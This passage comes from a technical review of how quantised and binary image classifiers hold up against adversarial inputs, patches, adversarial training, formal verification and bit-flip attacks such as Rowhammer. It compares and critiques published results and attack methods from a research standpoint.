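| 5 | 94.7% | 30.2% | 95.8% | 51.8% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 19.0% | 95.8% | 49.8% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 14.1% | 95.6% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 8.5% | 95.6% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 42.0% | 9.0% | 95.8% | 51.3% |

The 5-bit network gives the clearest comparison because it is as accurate as the full-precision network on clean images but 9 points less accurate under attack. The 1-bit network is harder to judge because it gets most clean images wrong. Under attack, it keeps 21% of its correct answers, more than the 2-bit network (10%) and about the same as the 4-bit network (20%).

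The proposed cause is error amplification. Suppose a 1-bit rule rounds activations below 0.5 to 0 and all others to 1, and a network has three activations of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.90. If an attack raises each activation by 0.04, none crosses the threshold and rounding erases the change. If it raises each by 0.10, the middle one rounds to 1 instead of 0. The Euclidean distance between the original and altered activations is then 0.17 before rounding and 1 afterwards.

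In a test on 128 images, rounding the first layer's activations to 3 bits in a Wide ResNet brought the activations before and after attack closer together for small attacks, but pushed them further apart once the attack budget exceeded about 3 grey levels. In a VGG-16, the relative difference between the two sets of activations grew from layer to layer, and it grew more with fewer bits. So even when the first layer erases much of a small change, a later layer can amplify what remains.

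The penalty limits this growth through the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. A chain of layers can stretch a distance by at most the product of the layers' constants. With a constant of 1.2 in each of 28 layers, that limit is about 165. For a layer with weight matrix $W$, the constant under the ℓ2 norm is the largest singular value of $W$. Computing this at every training step would be too slow, so the method adds a cheaper term to the ordinary loss $L$:

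$$L + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_l \|W_l^\top W_l - I\|^2.$$

If $W^\top W$ equals the identity matrix $I$, all the singular values are 1 and the layer doesn't stretch distances. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Shortcuts add a layer's input to its output, which can stretch distances again, so the method replaces the sum with a weighted average.

With the penalty, the 1-bit network's accuracy under FGSM rises from 9.0% to 51.3%, mainly because the penalty allows the network to train properly, as its clean accuracy shows. The full-precision network also improves, by 10 points, and ends only 2 points behind, so most of the 1-bit network's gain doesn't come from having 1 bit.

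Little of the improvement remains under PGD. With perturbations of up to 8 grey levels, accuracy is 1% for an ordinary full-precision network and 4% for a 1-bit network with a stronger penalty. *Defensive Quantization* also claims consistent gains against transfer attacks, but its CIFAR-10 results contradict this. When PGD images were generated on a separate VGG-16, accuracy at 8 levels was 64% for the ordinary network and 50% for the defended one. The defence works better combined with adversarial training, where it raised PGD accuracy at 8 levels from 43% to 50%.

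### Why the two studies disagree

The difference in attack budget is the most likely reason. Half a grey level is well within the range in which rounding reduced the effect of an attack on the first layer, while 8 levels is well above it. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, low-bit networks did better at small budgets, which fits this explanation. Attacking the Wide ResNet at half a level would be a simple test, but nobody seems to have run it.

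The networks also differ because Xiao and colleagues rounded weights as well as activations, started from a trained full-precision network, and excluded networks that failed to converge. That last criterion might have excluded the 1-bit Wide ResNet with 42% clean accuracy.

Budgets can't explain every reversal, though. *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024) used one quantisation method, DoReFa-Net, at every bit-width from 1 to 16 and found opposite trends on two datasets. It tested attacks only on images that each network classified correctly, so the accuracies below are already normalised. The last column gives the average ℓ2 size of the changes that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed.

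| Bits | FGSM, MNIST (ε = 0.25) | FGSM, CIFAR-10 (ε = 0.05) | Carlini–Wagner change, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 33.7% | 11.9% | 0.11 |
| 16 | 48.0% | 36.7% | 0.11 |
| 8 | 67.8% | 29.9% | 0.16 |
| 4 | 71.5% | 29.2% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 75.0% | 20.6% | 0.36 |
| 1 | 84.5% | 13.7% | 0.82 |

Among the quantised networks, using fewer bits improves robustness on MNIST but reduces it on CIFAR-10. The 16-bit network's accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-10 is three times that of the full-precision network. Sixteen bits give 65,536 levels, so rounding should change almost nothing, and the gap must have another cause. DoReFa-Net also clips activations to between 0 and 1 and passes the weights through a tanh function, and either could affect the gradient. A fair baseline would be a full-precision network with the same clipping.

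The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled every CIFAR-10 network on almost every image, but its changes to the images were seven times as large at 1 bit as at full precision. The Fraunhofer researchers count this as a form of resistance because larger changes are easier to detect. But the attack ran for only 25 gradient steps per trial, whereas Carlini and Wagner used thousands. The size of the changes found in a short run is only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial image, and that limit is likely to be further above the true distance for a network with a poor gradient.

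### Query attacks on 8-bit networks

An 8-bit network computes nearly the same function as its full-precision original, so a large difference between them under attack is suspicious. Huckelberry and colleagues found such differences when they compared their transfer attack on small CIFAR-10 classifiers with query attacks that Costa and Pinto ran on the same models in 2024. The table shows accuracy under attack, and clean accuracy was between 84.8% and 88.3%.

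| Attack | 8-bit | Full precision |
|---|---|---|
| PGD images from a copied network | 38.0% | 40.2% |
| Square (ℓ∞) | 82.3% | 6.1% |
| ZOO | 87.5% | 24.7% |
| Boundary | 6.5% | 7.7% |

8-bit networks appear very robust against Square and ZOO, but adversarial images made using the copied network damage both versions about equally. Images that fool the 8-bit network therefore exist, and the score-based attacks fail to find them, possibly because the network's scores come in coarse steps and don't change when an attack improves slightly. Boundary, which uses only labels, succeeds on both versions, although its largest pixel change was 0.08 on the 8-bit network and 0.01 on the other version.

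Huckelberry and colleagues' figures suggest that the transfer attack works on any version of the network and that some query attacks fail on quantised ones. This is a simpler explanation than their own conclusion that their attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware. If 8-bit rounding can raise accuracy under the Square attack from 6% to 82%, the much smaller lead of binary ImageNet networks under query attacks need not come from using 1 bit in particular.

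### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that covers a small part of an image and can change the pixels there by any amount. An attacker can print one on a sticker and put it in front of a camera. In *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024) used a method called LAVAN to make patches against full-precision networks, then applied them to low-bit versions of the same networks. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

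| Network | 32-bit | 8-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 87.2 | 83.7 | 80.7 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 98.1 | not given | 64.9 | 60.0 | 52.3 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 89.1 | 60.1 | not given | 55.3 | 50.7 |

*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, a later paper by the same group, reports success rates above 70% even at 2 bits, which holds for the LAVAN patch on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, where the rate is closer to 50%. GAP, another kind of patch, succeeds in only 41% to 50% of attempts against 2-bit CIFAR-10 networks.

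On ImageNet, most of the drop in the patches' effectiveness against Inception-v3 occurs by 8 bits. The 32-bit column shows a white-box attack and the others show transfers to a retrained network, so some of the drop may not come from lower precision. Retraining can't explain the whole drop, because Swin-S, a transformer that the researchers rounded to 8 bits without retraining, shows a similar one, from 91.8% to 62.1%. Testing the patches on a second full-precision network would show how much effectiveness they lose from a change of network alone.

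Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2026), in *TriQDef*, investigated why patches transfer at all. The gradients of full-precision and low-bit ImageNet networks are almost unrelated in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.05. But when the gradient maps are compared using a descriptor of their edges and textures, the similarity is about 0.8, and they argue that patches exploit this shared structure. The descriptor contains no negative numbers, so even unrelated maps would score well above zero, and the paper doesn't report what unrelated maps score.

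Their defence trains one network to run at several bit-widths and penalises features and gradients that are similar across those bit-widths. It reduced the success rate of unfamiliar LAVAN patches against 2-bit ImageNet networks to 30.7%, compared with 64.6% after ordinary training on patches.

None of these experiments included a binary network. Any protection binary networks get from rounding away small changes is unlikely to help much against a patch, because a patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount.

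## Adversarial training and formal verification of binary networks

Adversarial training makes binary networks much harder to fool on small images, but when the activations are also binary, part of the gain measured with PGD seems illusory. Formal verification could resolve this by proving that no perturbation up to a given size changes the network's classification of an image. So far, verification has proved difficult even for binary networks much smaller than an ImageNet classifier.

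### Weights that stop changing

In adversarial training, an attack alters each batch of images to fool the network in its current state, and the network then learns to classify the altered images correctly. Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i).$$

The attack, usually PGD, approximates the inner maximum. Each PGD step takes about as long as an ordinary training step, so training against a seven-step attack takes about eight times as long as normal training.

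Binary weights adapt to the attack more slowly than full-precision weights, which start to change the network's output at the first step. A binary weight changes only when its hidden real-valued copy crosses zero. Galloway and colleagues observed that the copies move away from zero as training converges, so fewer weights change sign. They trained their MNIST networks with Adam, an optimiser that moves each copy by roughly the learning rate, here 0.001, at every step. A copy that had settled at 0.8 would need about 800 steps in the same direction to flip its weight. The five epochs of adversarial training in their main experiment came to about 2,300 steps.

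This makes it difficult to time the start of a strong attack, which Galloway and colleagues call a balancing act. If the attack starts too early, the network may never learn to classify clean images, and if it starts too late, too few weights still flip.

Binary activations also complicate adversarial training, because the attack that creates the training images has to use a substitute gradient. If that gradient is poor, the images are too easy to classify. Training may also reward weights that make the attack fail while adversarial images still exist, since either a failed attack or real robustness lowers the loss.

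### Adversarially trained networks on MNIST

Galloway and colleagues first trained networks against FGSM for the last 5 of 15 epochs, with a budget that varied from image to image. They then trained new networks against 40-step PGD. The table gives accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.3, for networks with 256 filters in the first layer.

| Network | No adversarial training | FGSM training | PGD training |
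|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 17% | 70% | 85% |
| Binary, no scaling factor | 78% | 58% | not given |
| Binary, learned scaling factor | 16% | 41% | 86% |

The plain binary network's original 78% accuracy under attack was mostly due to gradient masking, so its lower accuracy after adversarial training does not necessarily mean that training made it less robust. A transfer attack at the same budget reduced the trained network's accuracy to 50%, lower than the 58% under direct attack, which shows that some masking remained.

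PGD training worked much better for the binary network with a scaling factor, if the network was wide enough. With 64 filters, it scored 67%, compared with 80% for the full-precision network. The gap was 9 points with 128 filters and had closed with 256. A binary network seems to need spare capacity to learn both the digits and their attacked versions. The widest scaled network kept 96% accuracy under the transfer attack, well above its accuracy under direct attack, so it shows no such sign of masking.

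These figures come from FGSM, a weaker attack than the one used in training. Against 100 steps of the targeted Carlini–Wagner attack, adversarial training raised a plain binary network's accuracy from 22% to 29%, but against 1,000 steps, accuracy was 19% with or without it. However, that attack uses the ℓ2 norm, and the training covered only ℓ∞ changes. MNIST is also an easy test because its pixels are nearly all black or white, so changing each by up to 77 grey levels leaves the digits readable.

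### Networks with only binary weights on CIFAR-10

Gupta and Ajanthan trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against seven-step PGD with a budget of 8 grey levels. They compared a full-precision network with three that had binary weights and real-valued activations. One of the three used BinaryConnect, which takes the signs of the hidden weights. The other two used methods that push the weights towards binary values through a tanh curve. The last column gives the lower of the accuracies obtained with their two ways of rescaling the logits.

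| Weights | FGSM | PGD | Rescaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 62.4% | 48.7% | 47.2% |
| Binary, BinaryConnect | 53.9% | 41.3% | 39.3% |
| Binary, GD-tanh | 56.1% | 42.8% | 42.1% |
| Binary, MD-tanh-S | 55.1% | 41.3% | 40.7% |

The binary networks are 5 to 8 points behind under the strongest attack. Rescaling lowers their accuracy by at most two points, whereas it lowered the accuracy of a similar network without adversarial training from 27% to zero. The MD-tanh-S network keeps 46.7% accuracy under Square, more than under PGD, as is normal when a network's gradients are informative. Most of the remaining accuracy therefore probably reflects real robustness.

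Li, Wang and Xin (2020), in *An Integrated Approach to Produce Robust Deep Neural Network Models with High Efficiency*, found a similar gap. They also binarised only the weights, and they used 20 steps of iterated FGSM with a perturbation limit of about 8 grey levels. The last two networks in the table add random noise inside the network. The ensemble averages the outputs of five jointly trained copies.

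| Network | Clean, full precision | Clean, binary weights | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, binary weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 76.3% | 66.8% | 46.7% | 40.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 77.8% | 70.3% | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| ResNet-20 with noise | 78.3% | 69.6% | 49.0% | 43.9% |
| Ensemble of five | 80.6% | 75.4% | 50.3% | 46.9% |

The gap almost disappears in normalised terms. ResNet-20 keeps 61.2% of its correct answers at full precision and 60.9% with binary weights. Li and colleagues conclude that binary weights don't make a network more vulnerable. That seems right for this comparison, although the binary network would still give a user fewer correct answers. The gap also narrows with size, as on MNIST. Binarisation lowers the ensemble's clean accuracy by 5 points and the single noisy network's by 9.

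Their method, Binary-Relax, partly avoids the problem of stuck weights by delaying full binarisation. During most of training, the network uses

$$u = \frac{\lambda\,\operatorname{proj}(w) + w}{\lambda + 1}$$

where $w$ is the real-valued weight, $\operatorname{proj}(w)$ its scaled binary version, and $\lambda$ a number that grows as training goes on. If $w$ is 0.6 and the binary version is 0.5, the network uses 0.55 when $\lambda$ is 1 and 0.51 when $\lambda$ is 9. Small updates therefore affect the output until late in training. The improvement over BinaryConnect was modest, between 0.9 and 1.7 points under the iterated attack.

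Li and colleagues also tested transfer attacks on a two-copy ensemble. Adversarial images made with another binary network reduced its accuracy to 52.7%, and those made with its own full-precision version reduced it to 55.7%, so a binary surrogate was slightly more effective here too. A direct attack was the strongest, reducing accuracy to 44.7%.

### A defence that works against PGD but not Square

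Results are very different for fully binarised networks. Zhao and colleagues tested five defences on CIFAR-10, using the full-precision ResNet-18 and the version binarised by the 2016 method. Two are forms of adversarial training. One trains against PGD, and the other, TRADES, penalises differences between the outputs for clean and altered images. The other three alter the image before it reaches the network, by JPEG compression, reducing the number of colour levels, or random resizing and padding. The table gives normalised accuracy at a budget of 0.03.

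| Network and attack | No defence | PGD training | TRADES | JPEG | Fewer colour levels | Random resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision, FGSM | 56.7% | 64.5% | 68.2% | 73.2% | 64.7% | 56.7% |
| Full precision, PGD | 12.8% | 52.8% | 60.2% | 82.1% | 45.1% | 12.4% |
| Full precision, Square | 18.2% | 55.3% | 61.3% | 82.2% | 83.4% | 65.7% |
| Binary, FGSM | 37.7% | 74.6% | 70.4% | 57.3% | 45.5% | 39.6% |
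| Binary, PGD | 2.8% | 68.0% | 65.4% | 48.7% | 8.2% | 4.2% |
| Binary, Square | 17.5% | 22.2% | 46.8% | 83.4% | 48.1% | 75.9% |

The published table also has two rows for the Boundary attack, and both have problems. The row labelled full precision repeats the binary network's Square results exactly. Those numbers must belong to Square, because the first, 17.48%, is also the binary network's Square result in the main CIFAR-10 table. Zhao and colleagues also write that PGD training barely helped the binary network against Square, which fits a rise from 17.5% to 22.2%. The row labelled binary starts at 63.67%, the full-precision network's figure in the main table, so it probably belongs to that network. The table therefore gives no reliable Boundary result for the defended binary network.

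Measured by PGD alone, the binary network is less robust than the full-precision network before adversarial training and more robust after it, with 68.0% accuracy against 52.8%. Square reduces the binary network's accuracy to 22.2% with the same budget, so PGD must have missed adversarial versions of at least two-thirds of the images that survived it. Zhao and colleagues ran Square on only 500 images, but the standard error is about 2 points, so chance can't explain the drop. The full-precision network scores about the same under both attacks.

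The query attack lowers accuracy more than PGD does. This is a clear sign of gradient masking, because query attacks rarely beat PGD when the gradient is informative. The network probably learned to make its substitute gradient useless, which is enough to defeat a training attack that relies on it. TRADES has the same problem to a lesser degree, with 65.4% accuracy under PGD and 46.8% under Square.

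The networks with only binary weights, which have exact gradients, did not show this effect. The contrast also casts doubt on Frickenstein and colleagues' results for adversarially trained XNOR-Net and ABC-Net networks. These networks have binary activations and beat full-precision networks on CIFAR-10, but only PGD results are available for them. Testing them with Square, or with PGD images made on a network with binary weights and real-valued activations, would be a good check.

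JPEG compression needs no retraining, which makes it attractive for small devices, but the reported results may overstate its protection. With JPEG compression, the full-precision network does worse under single-step FGSM (73.2%) than under PGD (82.1%), which is another sign of gradient masking. The attacks may not have taken the compression into account. Normalised accuracy also hides any loss on clean images, and Zhao and colleagues give no clean accuracies for the defended networks.

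### Adversarial training on ImageNet

None of these groups adversarially trained a binary network on ImageNet. Full-precision results at that scale suggest that doing so would be worth trying. For example, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Popovic and colleagues correctly classified about two-thirds of attacked images from 100 ImageNet classes.

Adversarial training on ImageNet takes a lot of computation but is feasible. Training for 120 epochs against seven-step PGD would take about as much computation as 960 ordinary epochs, and quicker methods exist. Limited network capacity may be the harder problem. Li and colleagues report that adversarial training lowers a full-precision ResNet-20's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 92% to 76%, and that binary weights lower it by another 9 points. Binary ImageNet networks already have low clean accuracy without adversarial training. The MNIST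 results suggest that a wider network would help, but widening uses some of the memory that binarisation saves.

### Turning a neuron into constraints

Formal verification tries to prove that no change to an image within the perturbation budget alters the predicted class. Attacks can't prove this because they can only find failures. A proof covers every possible attack within the budget, so gradient masking can't distort it.

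Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, wrote a binary network as a mixed-integer linear program. This is a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a single neuron, take three pixel values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5 with weights +1, −1 and −1. The sum is −0.2, so the neuron outputs −1. If an attacker changes the pixels by $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the sum becomes

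$$a = (0.6 + p_1) - (0.3 + p_2) - (0.5 + p_3), \qquad -\varepsilon \le p_i \le \varepsilon.$$

A variable $h$ records the output, with 1 for +1 and 0 for −1. Two inequalities tie it to the sum:

$$a \le U h, \qquad a \ge L(1-h),$$

where $L$ and $U$ are the lowest and highest values that $a$ can take.

With a budget of 0.05, the sum $a$ stays between −0.35 and −0.05. Setting $h$ to 1 would require $a$ to be at least 0, so this proves that the neuron can't flip. With a budget of 0.1, the sum can reach 0.1, and the solver finds a flip at $p = (0.1, -0.1, -0.1)$.

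The inputs to later layers are themselves +1 or −1, so the same neuron becomes a statement in logic. It outputs +1 when at least two of its three inputs match their weights. If $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ stand for "this input is +1", the condition is

$$(h_1 \lor \lnot h_2) \land (h_1 \lor \lnot h_3) \land (\lnot h_2 \lor \lnot h_3),$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". A SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy such a formula, can work on it directly. Writing out every combination doesn't scale, though. A neuron with 576 inputs, as in the first binary layers of ResNet-18, would need about $10^{172}$ clauses, so practical encodings add variables that keep a running count.

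Checking a whole network requires these constraints for every neuron. The solver then searches for the change that most increases a wrong class's score relative to the predicted one. If the predicted class stays ahead of every other class, the image is safe at that budget. Khalil and colleagues note that SAT solvers do better than integer programming at verification, which requires only a yes or no, while integer programming suits attacks, where the size of the score difference matters. Integer programming also handles the real-valued shortcuts and scaling factors of binary ImageNet networks more easily, because these can't be reduced to counting matches.

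### Why jumps make proofs hard

A neuron's output is fixed if no perturbation within the budget can change the sign of its sum. The solver may have to consider both possible outputs of each remaining neuron, so $k$ of them give up to $2^k$ combinations.

Many verification tools try to avoid this by calculating bounds on each layer's outputs. This works less well for the sign function than for ReLU, the usual activation function in full-precision networks, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a sum lies between −0.01 and 0.01, a ReLU outputs between 0 and 0.01, but a sign function may output either −1 or +1. When 30 of a neuron's 576 inputs are undecided in this way, its sum can vary by 60 under simple bounds.

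One advantage of binary arithmetic is that it limits rounding errors. Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but real devices round, so a proof can fail for an image very close to a class boundary. Sums of +1s and −1s are whole numbers, which devices compute exactly, so rounding affects only the parts of the network with real-valued numbers.

### Exact attacks on small networks

Khalil and colleagues could solve the full program only for small networks and small budgets, but the exact solutions showed that a gradient attack fell short of the best possible attack.

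IPROP, built for larger networks, solves one layer at a time. It first works out which outputs of the last hidden layer would most favour the wrong class. It then looks for outputs of the previous layer that would produce them, and continues back to the image, where it searches for pixel changes within the allowed limit. Reaching all the ideal outputs at once usually requires too large a change, so each round targets only a few more. For networks with two to five hidden layers and 100 to 500 neurons, a solver needed only a few seconds per layer.

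IPROP compared well with an iterated form of FGSM on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. But the gradient attack was at a disadvantage because Khalil and colleagues computed its gradient on an approximate network, which replaced the sign functions with ramps on both the forward and backward passes. They show that in a network with three layers of 30 neurons, the approximate outputs can differ greatly from the real ones. Such a replacement can badly weaken an attack. Gupta and Ajanthan's rescaled attack later did better than IPROP.

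The 2026 search runs on special-purpose Ising hardware and treats the problem as minimising a quadratic expression in variables that are 0 or 1. It has not reached a larger scale.

### Binary traffic-sign networks in the verification competition

Verification researchers compare their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. One of its benchmarks, which dates from 2023, contains three binary networks that classify German traffic signs into 43 classes. The networks have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters and take images of 30×30 to 64×64 pixels. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) also includes this benchmark.

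Each network is tested on three images with perturbation budgets of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably in grey levels, which makes 45 problems in total. A tool has up to eight minutes to solve each problem, either by proving the image safe or by producing an adversarial image. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, found adversarial images in 36 of the 45 problems. Two other tools found them in 22 and 1, and no tool proved any image safe.

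The same winner did much better on full-precision networks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Problems | Proved safe | Adversarial image found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, binary | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

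The comparison isn't a fair test of binarisation. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems. It left out images that a simpler verification method could prove safe, and kept only a small proportion, around 18%, with adversarial versions. The CIFAR-100 networks were also trained using that simpler method. Some of the VGG-16 problems let the attacker change only one pixel. The traffic-sign budgets go up to 15 grey levels, at which most networks without special training would fail, so 36 adversarial images are unsurprising. The nine remaining problems are more informative, because α,β-CROWN could neither prove these images safe nor find an attack, even though they are probably at the smaller budgets, where an image is most likely to be safe.

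The VGG-16 result also shows that the number of parameters isn't the main obstacle to verification. The number of undecided neurons matters more, and a binary ResNet-18 on ImageNet could have a great many. Its 16 binary convolutional layers take in about 1.7 million signs (+1 or −1) per image, compared with at most 2,500 in a network of five layers with 500 neurons each. If only 1% of the 1.7 million were undecided, the solver would have 17,000 yes-or-no choices to resolve. An ImageNet crop also has 12 times as many input values as the largest traffic-sign image.

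Full-precision networks trained to be easy to verify have made some progress towards ImageNet. Ladner and colleagues list one with 41.9% clean accuracy on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64×64 images. Verification proved that 28.4% of the test images were both correctly classified and safe from attack at a budget of one grey level. Training a binary network this way would be a natural next step because it could reduce the number of undecided signs, which are the main difficulty.

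A more immediate use for exact methods is to test the attacks. Researchers could train small fully binary networks, with and without scaling factors, and use a solver to find the true share of safe images. They could then compare that share with the estimates from PGD, rescaled PGD and Square. The attack with the closest estimate would be the best choice for ImageNet networks too large to verify.

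## Attacks that flip the stored weights of binary networks

A bit-flip attack changes a network's stored weights rather than the input image. Binary networks usually withstand such attacks much better than 8-bit or full-precision ones. On ImageNet, 13 chosen flips destroyed an 8-bit network's accuracy, while a binary network kept a little accuracy after 5,000 flips. In a later experiment, five flips reportedly destroyed almost all of a binary network's accuracy, possibly because they changed values that weren't binary.

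### How an attacker flips a bit

DRAM, the main memory of most computers and phones, stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Repeatedly activating one row makes charge leak from the rows next to it. If enough leaks before the memory refreshes itself, a stored bit flips. This technique, called Rowhammer, lets a program change memory it has no permission to write to. Only some cells are weak enough to flip. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) explains that the attacker finds these cells by hammering its own memory, then tricks the operating system into placing the victim's network there.

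Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *No Data, No Optimization*, list other ways to flip stored weights, such as malicious firmware, a peripheral with direct access to memory, and brief disturbances of the supply voltage. These matter more for microcontrollers, many of which have no DRAM. Someone who holds the device may be able to rewrite the whole stored network.

### Exponent bits and sign bits

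A 32-bit floating-point weight has one sign bit $s$, eight exponent bits that form a number $e$, and 23 mantissa bits that form a number $m$. Its value is

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{2^{23}}\right).$$

The effect of a flip depends on which of these bits it hits:

| Stored weight | Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 32-bit | lowest mantissa bit | about 0.049999997 |
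| 0.05, 32-bit | sign | −0.05 |
| 0.05, 32-bit | highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| 0.05, 8-bit in steps of 0.001 | highest bit | −0.078 |
| +1, binary | the only bit | −1 |

One would expect binary networks to resist bit flips well, because a flip can't make a binary weight large enough to dominate its layer's output.

Sign flips can still damage a network. Galil and colleagues flipped bits in the largest weights of 11 full-precision image classifiers. After ten flips, sign flips had done more damage than exponent flips in six of them. ResNet-18 lost more of its correct answers to exponent flips (99.9%) than to sign flips (70.6%). The results may be mixed partly because a weight of 2 or more already has its highest exponent bit set, so flipping that bit shrinks the weight almost to zero.

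Their approximation for the damage from a sign flip gives another reason to expect binary networks to do well. Flipping the sign of a weight $w$ changes it by $-2w$, and in a trained network this raises the loss by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-2w)^2 H = 2w^2H,$$

where $H$ measures how sharply the loss curves as that weight changes. At equal $H$, a weight ten times larger than its neighbours does a hundred times the damage. Full-precision networks have such outliers, but the weights in a binary filter are all the same size.

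### Choosing which bits to flip

Random bit flips rarely do much harm to a quantised network. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, found that 100 random flips reduced the accuracy of an ImageNet ResNet-18 by less than one percentage point. When they searched for the most damaging bits instead, flipping 13 of the network's 93 million bits reduced accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. Their search ranks the bits within each layer using the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. It then compares the top candidates from different layers, flips the most damaging one and repeats. The attacker needs the weights and a small batch of labelled images.

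Rakin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RA-BNN*, ran this attack on CIFAR-10 networks and counted the flips needed to bring accuracy down to about 10%, the level of random guessing:

| Network | 8-bit | Binary weights only | Binary weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 28 | 89 | 1,080 |
| Small VGG | 34 | 48 | 1,969 |
| ResNet-18 | 17 | 157 | 666 |

Most of the added resistance comes from the binary activations, which the comparison of exponent and sign bits doesn't explain. Rounding activations to +1 or −1 may remove much of the error that a flipped weight causes. If a binary filter adds up 576 products that behave like coin tosses, the sums typically lie within about 24 (the square root of 576) of zero. One flipped weight moves each sum by 2, which changes the sign of only about 3% of the filter's outputs. With real-valued activations, the whole change would pass to the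 next layer.

The search may also be worse at finding the right bits. With binary activations, its gradients pass through substitutes for the sign function, just as in an attack on the image. The substitute that Rakin and colleagues use in training becomes steeper and narrower, and by the end it passes back no gradient for inputs further than about 0.14 from zero. If the attack used this final version, and the inputs had a standard deviation of 1, about nine-tenths of them would be outside this range. The attack could therefore have needed some of its 1,080 flips on ResNet-20 because the search was weak. Rakin and colleagues don't test for this.

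Binary weights on their own give limited protection against an attacker who wants the network to make a particular mistake. *T-BFA* (2020) describes a targeted version of the bit-flip attack. With binarisation, the attack needed about five times as many flips, but it still succeeded more than 97% of the time with tens of flips or fewer.

### 5,000 flips on ImageNet

Rakin and colleagues' ImageNet networks are versions of ResNet-18. Unlike most binary networks, theirs have binary weights in every layer, including the first and last. The activations are binary too, except for the inputs to those two layers.

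| Version of ResNet-18 | Size (million bits) | Clean accuracy | Flips | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 93.6 | 69.1% | 13 | 0.11% |
| Binary | 11.7 | 51.9% | 5,000 | 4.33% |
| Binary, widened | 73.1 | 60.9% | 5,000 | 37.1% |

The ordinary binary network loses 92% of its correct answers, but only after the attacker has changed one weight in every 2,300. The widened network loses 39% and is more accurate on clean images. However, it needs more than six times the memory of the ordinary binary network and 78% of the memory of the 8-bit one, so widening gives up most of the storage that binarisation saved.

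Rakin and colleagues say that the widened network completely defeats the attack. This claim depends on their limit of 5,000 flips, which they base on an earlier experiment that took about 95 hours to flip 91 bits on a protected system. At that rate, 5,000 flips would take around seven months. The limit makes sense for an attacker using precise Rowhammer flips, but not for one who can rewrite the stored file. Even within that limit, the claim fails on some of their CIFAR-10 networks. The widened ResNet-20 fell to 10% accuracy after 1,150 flips, hardly more than the 1,080 needed for the ordinary binary version. A targeted attack reduced the widened ResNet-18 to 11% after 4,230 flips.

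### How the network grows

Doubling the number of channels in every layer roughly quadruples a network's size, because each layer then has twice as many inputs and outputs. The method in *RA-BNN*, which first appeared in a 2021 preprint, instead learns how many channels each layer needs.

Each output channel has a mask that is either 0 or 1, and a channel whose mask is 0 contributes nothing. Training gradually adjusts a real number behind each mask. A smooth S-shaped function turns this number into a value between 0 and 1, with some random noise added, and the mask is 1 if the result is at least 0.5. The noise lets training try out channels close to the threshold. The backward pass ignores the threshold and uses the slope of the smooth function, much as the straight-through estimator does for the sign function.

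The network starts at its normal width and gains a channel whenever a new mask first switches from 0 to 1. The weights and masks train together until growth levels off. The method then discards the channels still switched off, removes the masks and retrains the wider network.

A wider layer should resist flips better, because each weight contributes a smaller share of the sum. Rakin and colleagues found only a small effect in an 8-bit ResNet-20, where quadrupling the width raised the number of flips needed from 28 to 36. The gain on ImageNet is far larger, but they didn't compare their learned widths with a uniformly widened binary network of the same size.

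### Five flips instead of 5,000

Galil and colleagues' attack needs no images and no gradients. It looks at the first ten layers, picks the largest weights, with at most one from each filter kernel, and reverses their signs. They focus on early layers because an error there passes through all the later ones. On a binarised ResNet-18, they report these losses, as a share of clean accuracy:

| Flips | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
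|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers lost | 0.14% | 12.9% | 60.7% | 90.4% | 96.5% |

Here, five flips did about as much damage as 5,000 did to Rakin and colleagues' binary network. Galil and colleagues conclude that binarisation alone offers negligible protection.

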